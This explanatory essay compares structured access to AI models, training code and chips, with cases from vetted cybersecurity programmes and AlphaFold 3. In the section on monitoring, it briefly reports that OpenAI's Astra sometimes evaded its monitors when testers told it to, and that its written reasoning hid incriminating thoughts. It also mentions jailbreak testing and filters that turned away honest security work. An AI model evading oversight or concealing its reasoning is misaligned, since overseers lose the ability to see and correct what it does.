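# Structured access to AI training code and computing hardware, compared with access to trained models

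## What structured access is, and what it could be applied to

Structured access is a way of letting people use a technology without giving them a copy of it. In artificial intelligence, the developer usually keeps a trained model on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet and receive the results. Toby Shevlane introduced the term in a 2022 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*.

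Structured access falls between the older options of publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it private. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his short summary of the chapter, sees risks in both. Developers who publish a model generally cannot find out how people use it or stop them. Withholding a model prevents outside researchers from studying its dangers and everyone else from benefiting from it.

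Nearly all of the chapter concerns finished models. Shevlane adds in a single sentence that the same principle could extend to the software and hardware that developers use to train models, but he does not develop the idea. Whether the principle does extend depends on how far training software and hardware share the features of models that his argument relies on.

### Information and tools

Shevlane starts from the observation that software is both information, which people can read, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without reading it. Someone who looks up a train time on a website, for example, uses the railway's software without learning anything about its code. AI researchers who argued about publication had mostly treated their work as information, so they asked how much of it to disclose: the paper alone, the paper with the code, or the trained model as well.

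In Shevlane's view, partial disclosure is weak because it does not separate good uses from bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) announced the release of the model and its training code, but they withheld the generation code. The model produces only probabilities for the next fragment of text, so it needs a separate program, the decoder, to build a reply by choosing one fragment after another. A footnote gave "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason for withholding the decoder.

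Outsiders soon filled the gap by writing their own decoders. Microsoft's project web page, *DialoGPT* (2019), left users to supply a decoder and pointed to several of these, one of them ten lines long. Microsoft also named a handful in the notes to its public code, including a bot for the messaging service Telegram. Leaving out the decoder had made the model slightly harder for everyone to use, since a researcher who wanted to study offensive output needed one just as much as a person who wanted to spread it. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration with toxicity controls, where they could choose the users and filter the output. This is close to what Shevlane recommends, but anyone could download the model and use it without going through the demonstration.

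DialoGPT is an easy example for his argument because the missing program was trivial to write. A developer who withholds something harder to rebuild gains more time, but still delays honest and dishonest users alike.

Shevlane therefore proposes that developers let people use the tool without giving them the information behind it. This requires two kinds of control. *Use controls* limit who may use a system, for what, and how. For example, OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. OpenAI's rules forbade targeted political advertising, and the company could watch for violations and cut off violators. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop a user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. A user who could extract the model, or retrain it until it no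 longer refused anything, could get around OpenAI's rules, so the use controls are only as strong as the modification and reproduction controls.

A developer can try to build controls on use and protections against unauthorised changes into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane prefers the cloud, meaning the developer's servers, because it gives the developer more scope for both. A user with a local copy can take the whole program apart in private, whereas a user of a cloud service sees only their requests and the answers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) also notes that a developer can keep charging fees and adding safeguards while its model is behind an API, but gives up both by publishing it.

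Shevlane also invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are apparent. Cloud access leaves developers more time to change course, since they can restrict or close the service if they discover serious harm.

Shevlane wants outside researchers to have deeper access than a text box, for instance to versions of the model saved during training, or to a facility where they submit analysis code and get back only the results. But the more a developer exposes, the more a thief can exploit, and he calls for research into reducing that trade-off. In the online discussion of *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, one commenter objected that monitoring users and enforcing the rules could take a lot of labour, and that people with prohibited aims have every incentive to hide them. The person who replied was hopeful about automated monitoring,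 but conceded that a user's queries and the model's outputs will not always reveal enough. This limit matters more for training than for chatbots, because a request to a chatbot at least contains words about the task.

Shevlane also compares structured access with an example from outside software, the screening of DNA synthesis orders. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA sends the sequence to a manufacturer, which can check the sequence for dangerous pathogens and verify the customer's credentials before shipping. The customer doesn't need a synthesis machine, but the manufacturer loses control of the DNA once it ships. The comparison works as well as it does because the order specifies what the customer will receive, whereas an order for computer chips contains no such description.

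### Weights, training code and chips

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model. *Training code* is the software that produces a model from data, including the program that splits the work across many chips. Inference code, by contrast, only runs a finished model. The decoder that Microsoft withheld was inference code, and the training code for DialoGPT was public from the start. *Chips* are the processors that do the arithmetic, and the field uses *compute* to mean both the chips and the computing power they supply.

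Developers can release a model's weights, training data and training code separately. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights without the data, code or recipes behind them. But in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the weights, training data, training code and training logs of a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, and described how long the training took.

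A training run of this kind begins with weights that are little better than random. The training code feeds the chips batches of text split into *tokens*, which are fragments of about a word or less. For each token, the chips compute the model's prediction of what comes next, compare it with the actual text and calculate how to adjust every weight to reduce the error slightly. The code divides this work among the chips, combines their adjustments, saves copies of the weights at intervals and restarts the run when a machine fails. The process repeats with new text, and the final product is the file of weights.

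The main training stage for Olmo 3's larger model, which has 32 billion weights, covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them, or nearly a million chip-hours. A single H100 would have needed more than a century. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for this stage. Including the later stages, which taught the model to reason and follow instructions, training took about 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

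The weights produced by those 56 days of training take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who obtains the file gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. A description of the model isn't enough to reconstruct the weights, so someone without the file would have to train the model again with their own chips.

A competent programmer can write training code from scratch by following a published description of the method. At small scale, this has become very cheap. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a complete program of about 8,000 lines, written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that trains a simple chatbot. Training takes four hours on eight rented H100s and costs about $100. For *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish language model with 151 million weights, an AI assistant wrote and ran the training code, and the bills for the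 whole project came to about $286.

These are small and simple compared with a leading model, and writing code that keeps a thousand chips busy for weeks is a different engineering problem. Ettinger and colleagues say that crashes and other engineering problems helped keep their cluster from running at full speed. They also report that improvements to their method and software made one stage of training, reinforcement learning, four times faster. Good code therefore lets a company train with fewer chips, which gives it a reason to keep its own code private. Still, a lot of serious training code is public. *K2-Horizon* (2026) was released with the training framework for six models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. The best private code may well be better, but a newcomer can build on what is public.

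Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are valuable to regulators because they are physical goods. Data, algorithms and trained models suffer from the "copy problem": once they are published, others can copy and reshare them at almost no cost, even after the original is gone. A chip has finite capacity, and while one party is using it, another cannot. Anyone who wants to compute must have chips or rent time on them, and whoever has the chips can shut a user out, in the crudest case by switching off the power. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes compute as "easy to meter and to deny".

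In a survey of existing policies, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises governments' rules for assuming various technical abilities to control hardware without demonstrating them. Locating a building full of chips is easier than learning what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues note that discovering a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that most data centres also host work unrelated to AI.

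### Four questions

Shevlane's case for cloud access to models depends on four facts about them, each of which raises a question about training code and chips. The first question is whether people can copy them, because controls on modification and reproduction fail as soon as one copy escapes. The second is whether the provider can withdraw access, which is the way out of the Collingridge dilemma. The third is whether the provider can see how people use them, and the fourth is whether it can tell harmful uses from harmless ones. If it can't, a use control can only give a person full access or none, which was the fault Shevlane found with partial disclosure.

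The table gives first answers, open to correction by actual cases.

| | Weights | Training code | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it? | Yes, exactly and almost for free, once they have the file | Yes, and they can also rewrite it without ever seeing the original | No; they have to buy, rent or manufacture more |
| Can the provider withdraw access? | Yes, as long as the file stays on its servers | Yes, as long as it runs the code for customers and does not hand it out | A landlord can at once; a seller mostly cannot |
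| Can the provider see the use? | Requests and answers, through an interface; nothing after a download | Only on its own machines | Number and location, to a large extent; the work itself, only with the operator's help |
| Can the provider tell harmful uses from harmless ones? | Sometimes, from the content of requests | Hardly, from the code; better, from the data that customers bring | Hardly; the scale of the work is a rough substitute |

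Shevlane devised structured access for trained models, but chips suit it better in one respect, because they are harder to copy. Someone who steals a model's file can copy it and run it without the interface, whereas someone who steals a chip has only that chip. Training code is the least suited of the three in this respect, because competitors could write their own even if the code never leaked. Withholding it therefore protects a developer's advantage in speed and quality more than it limits who can train models.

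Whether a provider can withdraw access depends more on the arrangement than on what is being accessed. A company that rents out chips, or runs its training code on behalf of customers, offers arm's-length use of a tool in Shevlane's sense, whereas one that ships chips to a buyer has handed them over. "Access to hardware" covers both situations, but only renting is structured access in the strict sense, unless the seller can keep some control over the chip after delivery.

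For training code and hardware, telling uses apart is the hardest of the four. The same code can train a model on medical records or on malware, and the chips do much the same arithmetic in both cases. The data reveals the purpose, as does what people later do with the finished model. A supplier that wants to know the purpose has to inspect its customers' data, which reduces their privacy, or judge by the customer's identity and the amount of computing. The amount of computing is a crude guide. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute. Very large runs are usually for commercial products.

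Access to models and access to chips also differ in who has control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still treats structured access as a developer's decision about its own interface. Shevlane allowed that a neutral third party might one day decide which uses to permit, and that governments might prohibit some outright, but in his account the developer holds the model file, runs the server, reads the requests and writes the rules. With chips, those powers are usually split among different parties. The owner of a data centre can refuse a customer but may not know what the customer is building, and a government that fears the result may control neither the data centre nor the code.

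## Trained models: from GPT-2's staged release to the vetted access of 2026

In 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later built ChatGPT, trained its text-generating model GPT-2 in several sizes. It published the smaller versions first, because it believed they would write less convincing fake news, and the larger ones later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls this selective disclosure rather than structured access, and makes the same criticism of DialoGPT. A smaller model is worse at everything, so withholding the large one limited honest users as much as propagandists, and anyone who downloaded a copy could alter it.

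From 2020, OpenAI gave approved users access to its next model, GPT-3, through a web page or the API. It considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. Staff judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

Outside developers who built applications on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's approval too. OpenAI did not want open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that a bot confined to mathematics would probably be approved. To keep a bot on topic, a developer could put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the bot declined to discuss politics, and hope the model would continue the pattern. Shevlane points out that OpenAI saw these prompts and could in theory notice if a developer later loosened them. A company that hosts its own model can also relax its rules as easily as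 it can tighten them, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI's best-known product was an open-ended chatbot.

### Who gets the strongest models

In 2026 the leading companies sell their newest models to the public but restrict access to certain abilities, especially in cybersecurity. A model that finds a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that an attacker could use, helps both the owner to repair it and an intruder to break in. The next step after finding a vulnerability is to develop an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw.

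In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme that gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release the model to anyone else. When it enlarged the programme, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. By June more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

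Since June, Anthropic has offered one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users. The latest version of both, 5.2, dates from November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (trying to break into a system in order to test its defences) and most biology research. Automatic classifiers detect such requests, and an older model answers them instead of Fable. These limits have changed over time. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that version could look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them.

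Security professionals who need more can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
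| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic asks for documents it can check independently, but it accepts the organisation's own attestation for some internal safeguards, such as background checks on staff.

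An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page explained why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm who the applicant is, whether someone could divert the capability, and whether local law could compel the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

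These checks matter because a penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, word for word, so a provider cannot tell from the text alone whether the use is harmful. Although a model provider can read every request, Anthropic found that content alone was not enough for the most sensitive work, so it also considers the user's identity, as a chip supplier has to. Some uses remain prohibited at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference.

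Admission does not entitle a customer to pass its access on. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate approval, usually for a managed service in which its own staff operate the model and the clients receive only finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user can steer a model he talks to directly, but has much less scope if he receives only a patch or an alert. In Anthropic's product Claude Security, for example, Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and the customer never writes a prompt. The list would still be useful to an attacker who submitted someone else's code, so the arrangement relies on customers scanning only their own.

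OpenAI's system is similar. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. The rating means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

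OpenAI released Astra to the public within days but restricted its use for advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got access for that work first, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, the tier of its vetting programme for defenders. A second tier, Daybreak Red, serves people who test systems by attacking them. In November, some Daybreak Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI says is better than Astra at most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse them. Daybreak has thousands of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

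### Refusals, monitoring and withdrawal

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate for ordinary requests would be different, since these prompts were attacks. As further safeguards, OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor conversations and later investigates suspicious accounts. It also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

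Filters of this kind also block legitimate work. When Fable 5 came out, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some honest security work would be turned away. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. That means less interference for users, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

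To monitor how customers use a model, a supplier has to keep records. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Some customers are exempt, and the company is developing a system that would run its monitoring checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Security firms handle their clients' secrets, so a supplier that monitors their use of the model also holds material the firms would rather not share.

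OpenAI monitors the model as well as the user. Astra can operate other software by itself, and classifiers check its reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised. If they raise an alarm, the task pauses until the user has reviewed it, or stops if it came through the API. Shevlane's controls were meant to stop users from misusing or altering a system, while these also guard against a system that exceeds its instructions. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concedes that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating thoughts, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A provider that can read all the text passing through its servers therefore may not see everything the model is doing.

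The greatest strength of cloud models is that the provider can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. If an organisation on the company's developer platform exceeds its permitted number of users in the two upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number is back within the limit.

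The largest withdrawal so far followed a government order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. It then restored Mythos to some US organisations with the government's approval, but Fortune (2026) reported in late June that Fable remained restricted. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

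Americans lost access along with everyone else, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to sort millions of customers by nationality. A provider can withdraw access selectively only if it already knows who its users are.

### How long the gate holds

Keeping a model on a server does not stop other developers from training one that is nearly as good and publishing its weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that these *open-weight* models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If that range held for Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, an open-weight equal would have been due between August and November. These estimates are based on tests, and a model that matches another on a test can still be weaker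 at long, messy work. They also describe past models, so the next gap could be longer or shorter.

Closed models also overtake each other. Anthropic reports that in a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them, while Opus 5.5, from a line the company sells to everyone, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Capabilities exceptional enough to need their own access restrictions soon appeared in an ordinary product, and the vetting programme now covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

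Anthropic describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before comparable models become generally available or reach attackers, and it never presented the restrictions on access as permanent. A few months may be enough if defenders use them well. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, began issuing fixes. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in a comment on Mythos 5.2 that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that the new model roughly doubled the previous model's discovery figures. Each generation finds flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need a new head start every time, and a repair protects only the people who install it.

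Someone can also copy a model without stealing its file, by sending it a large number of requests, collecting the answers and training another model to imitate them. Shevlane calls this model stealing, and the companies now call it *distillation*. It doesn't recover the weights, and the copier still needs chips and usually a reasonably good model to start from, but it saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The new model also belongs to the copier, who can leave out the original's safeguards. Distillation therefore gets around the modification and reproduction controls through the same channel that was supposed to enforce them.

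Shevlane suggested quotas on the number of requests. A quota slows a copier down, but it also limits heavy users with honest purposes, and a determined copier can spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic has added filtering. When Fable 5 detected a request that looked like distillation, it passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* explains. The company says it strengthened these defences in version 5.2, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI reported in November that more groups were trying to distil its models.

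These reports come from the companies themselves, and both have a commercial reason to object to copying, because a copy could compete with their own models. The division between Fable and Mythos probably gives some protection where it matters most. A copier who uses the public version gets Opus's answers on exploits and most biology research, and has to pass the vetting to get better ones. For general abilities such as programming, the public version gives answers of the model's full quality, so the provider has to work out which paying customers are using them to reproduce those abilities.

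### Deeper access for researchers

Outside researchers often need access to more than a model's outputs. For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what kinds of access they used and wanted. Lack of access frequently limited the research, but the kind of access needed varied greatly between research areas. They therefore recommended a dedicated research API based on "minimal sufficient access", which means giving each study the access it needs and no more.

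The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security of third-party access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, a researcher sends requests and sees only the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited internal information, such as the scores the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. *White-box* access provides the weights, along with the design, training data and development records.

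Deeper access carries the risk of theft that Shevlane warned of. Scores for every possible fragment contain far more information than the single fragment the model outputs, so they make distillation easier. When outsiders have full access to the weights, a single leak can permanently end the developer's control. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. They match these risks against six types of access and assign the countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. Some of the principles are ordinary security practice, such as granting access only for a fixed period and only to what the work requires.

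Their framework came out of three workshops in late 2025 and draws on 39 experts, some from the AI companies, so its severity ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. Google supported the project financially. The framework covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators. Within those limits, it makes Shevlane's trade-off between openness and theft easier to manage, because a developer can match each study to a level of exposure. It does not settle who decides which researchers should get access, and a developer that chooses its own examiners can turn away those most likely to embarrass it.

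### The objection that access centralises power

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives AI developers too much power. They may make bad decisions about who can use what, especially since they also sell the service, and they may not have to answer to anyone.

His first reply is that developers need not decide alone. A government can require them to enforce its laws, as it requires shops not to sell alcohol to children, or it can set standards for who may use which capabilities. He also imagines a central repository where one expert organisation would manage access to many developers' models.

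The second reply is that open release may not spread power. Shevlane borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a *freedom* to act and a *power* over what others may do. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no say in how anyone else uses it. Open release also makes collective rules harder to enforce. The weak don't necessarily gain the most from a technology that everyone can have. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't spread the power of arrest, because only the police may lawfully use them, and an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss.

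The programmes of 2026 make the objection stronger than it was when Shevlane wrote. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. An admitted testing firm has an advantage over a rejected competitor. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the new decision. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

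Shevlane's second reply is only partly convincing. He is right that a downloaded copy of a model gives nobody a say over other people's conduct. But a hospital checking its own software only wants a tool that a supplier can't take away, and a downloaded copy would give it that. The handcuffs comparison suits surveillance, where the benefit depends on authority the user already has, better than bug-finding, where anyone who maintains a program can repair it. The stronger argument for restricting bug-finding tools is that attackers would get them too, but that concerns safety and doesn't address the complaint about power.

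His first reply depends on institutions that hardly exist yet. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, so the company no longer decides everything alone. But no other government takes part, and the June order showed that the US could cut off users around the world who have no vote in its elections. Shevlane hoped that structured access could keep AI from governments that would use it for repression, and Anthropic's caution about military and police suppliers partly serves that aim. Neither the government's role nor Anthropic's caution gives rejected applicants an independent body to appeal to. The reply shows that structured access could be accountable, but until such a body exists, the people it excludes have to take the provider's judgement on trust.

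## Training code kept private: AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is an AI model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules and how they fit together. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In May 2024 they described the method in the journal *Nature* and let scientists use the model through a website, but did not release the code or the weights. Six months later they published the code that runs the model and offered the weights to approved academics. The training code remains private.

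A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends on that shape. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicted shapes so well that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also covers DNA, RNA and *ligands*, smaller molecules that attach to a protein, as many drugs do.

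DeepMind also withheld the training code for AlphaFold 2, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. But scientists could download that model and run it themselves, and they adapted it to many new purposes. They protested in 2024 mainly because they could not do the same with AlphaFold 3.

### A website in place of the code

The website, AlphaFold Server, is structured access in Shevlane's sense. A scientist enters the molecules, and Google's computers return a predicted structure. Google allowed only non-commercial use, restricted the choice of ligands and set a limit of ten predictions a day. It soon raised the limit to 20, and users could later make 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

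These limits made the paper's claims hard to check. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the server could not handle new drug-like molecules, even though predictions for such molecules were among the paper's central claims. The daily limit ruled out other checks. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) had found that predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets kept improving as they ran the model from more random starting points, up to 1,000, and took the best result. If each start counted as one prediction, a user limited to ten a day would need 100 days to repeat this for a single antibody.

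Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked for the code repeatedly during the review and never received it. More than 650 scientists endorsed the letter within days, and the total eventually passed 1,000, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The journal normally expects researchers to make code available on reasonable request, but she said it allows exceptions and considers many factors, including biosecurity. In such cases it may accept *pseudocode*, an outline of a program's steps that people can read but a computer cannot run. The AlphaFold 3 paper included pseudocode, which Wankowicz and colleagues said would take months to turn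 into a working program.

Some readers of Retraction Watch thought the complaint was unreasonable. One suggested that a dozen students could log in and together produce 7,000 structures a month. That would help an honest laboratory, but anyone else could get around the limit in the same way. Another would rather companies published their advances with restrictions than kept them secret. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that a paper with so little disclosure belonged on a company website. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, suggested posting the paper as a preprint, without peer review, until everything needed to reproduce the results was available.

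### What Google released in November 2024

After more than 500 scientists signed the letter, the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*. In an *Addendum* (2024) to the *Nature* paper, Abramson and colleagues called the newly released program the "underlying inference code".

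| Part of the system | May 2024 | After November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Method, including pseudocode | Published | Published |
| Use through the website | Non-commercial, with limits | Non-commercial, with limits |
| Inference code | Private | Public |
| Weights | Private | On request, for non-commercial use |
| Training code | Private | Private |

Scientists request the weights through a form, and Google aims to answer within three working days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page says that access is at the company's "sole discretion" and that users must receive the weights directly from Google. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, universities, charities, government bodies and news organisations may use the weights, but only for non-commercial work. Understanding AI adds that scientists may not fine-tune the model (train it further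 for a new task) or distil it.

These terms are modification and reproduction controls, but once the weights are on a university's computer, Google has only the contract to enforce them.

Google has been less protective of the inference code. The code page now lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, although Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form lists a Creative Commons licence that forbids it. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* also reported a Creative Commons licence at the time of release. A drug company gains little from the Apache licence, because the program can't make predictions without the weights.

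The November release was enough for most scientists, who wanted to run the model on their own molecules. But some checks of the paper require retraining the model. Abramson and colleagues tested ligand predictions on PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of proteins with ligands attached, all published in 2021 or later. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms were on average within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, using an average that gives large errors more weight.

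The standard model was trained on structures published up to September 2021, so its training data might have included some of the test answers. Abramson and colleagues therefore trained a second version for the test, using data only up to September 2019. They published this version's predictions, which outsiders can inspect. Outsiders who have the standard model's weights can also test that model on newer structures. But they would need the training code to repeat the original experiment from the beginning or to find out how much a particular part of the training data contributed.

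### How others could rewrite the code

The paper and its supplement explain how the model works in enough detail for a specialist to write a new version. The model first compares a protein with related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. It then builds a table of relationships between every pair of parts in the molecule and passes it through 48 blocks of calculation. A final module turns this table into atom positions.

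That module uses *diffusion*, a method also common in image generators. During training, the program displaces the atoms of a known structure at random, and the network learns to predict where they belong. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and corrects them step by step to produce a structure. Each training step in the main stage used 256 samples of molecular data with 48 displaced versions of each, or 12,288 in all. The supplement gives the pseudocode and many of the other settings.

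The team had found some of these settings by trial and error. Early versions produced neat structures for parts of proteins that are actually disordered. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an older AlphaFold model, which showed such regions as long loops, to the training data. They also found that some of the model's abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving. They changed how often the model was trained on each kind of data, and chose the saved version with the best weighted average across many measures.

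By publishing these solutions, the team spared its imitators many failed experiments. Even so, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who leads one of the rebuilding projects, told Understanding AI that training a copy was "finicky". Improving predictions for one kind of molecule could worsen them for another. A rebuilder's code and data probably differ from DeepMind's in small ways, so settings that worked for DeepMind may need adjusting.

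Replacing the missing data cost more than replacing the missing code. DeepMind had started from public databases but processed them heavily, lining up the sequences of related proteins for comparison and using AlphaFold 2 to predict tens of millions of extra structures for training. AlQuraishi's project, OpenFold, had to repeat this work. It had used about $17 million worth of donated computing by December 2025, according to its business development manager, and AlQuraishi estimated that the data alone had cost around $15 million. Those rough figures leave about $2 million for everything else, including training.

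OpenFold had earlier rebuilt AlphaFold 2, which was much easier. The first training run largely succeeded, although preparing the data took four million hours of donated computing. For AlphaFold 3, OpenFold had to generate about 100 times as much data.

### The rebuilds

AlQuraishi was working on a copy of AlphaFold 3 in June 2024, a month after the paper came out, but other groups finished theirs first.

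| Model | Developer | Release | Time after the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US company | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and the drug company Recursion | June 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenFold3-preview | Columbia University and the OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | 17 months |

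ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also released a version within months. Drug Discovery Online (2025) names its model as Protenix.

Understanding AI calls the earlier releases partial replications. OpenFold took longer because it wanted to publish everything needed to train the model, including the data. OpenFold describes its version as "fully open source" and trainable, and says the training code supports all of AlphaFold 3's features. Macinchem, a chemistry website, notes that the licence allows commercial use. The delay for someone who wanted to train such a model, not just run one, was therefore up to 17 months, although a capable group could have written its own code sooner.

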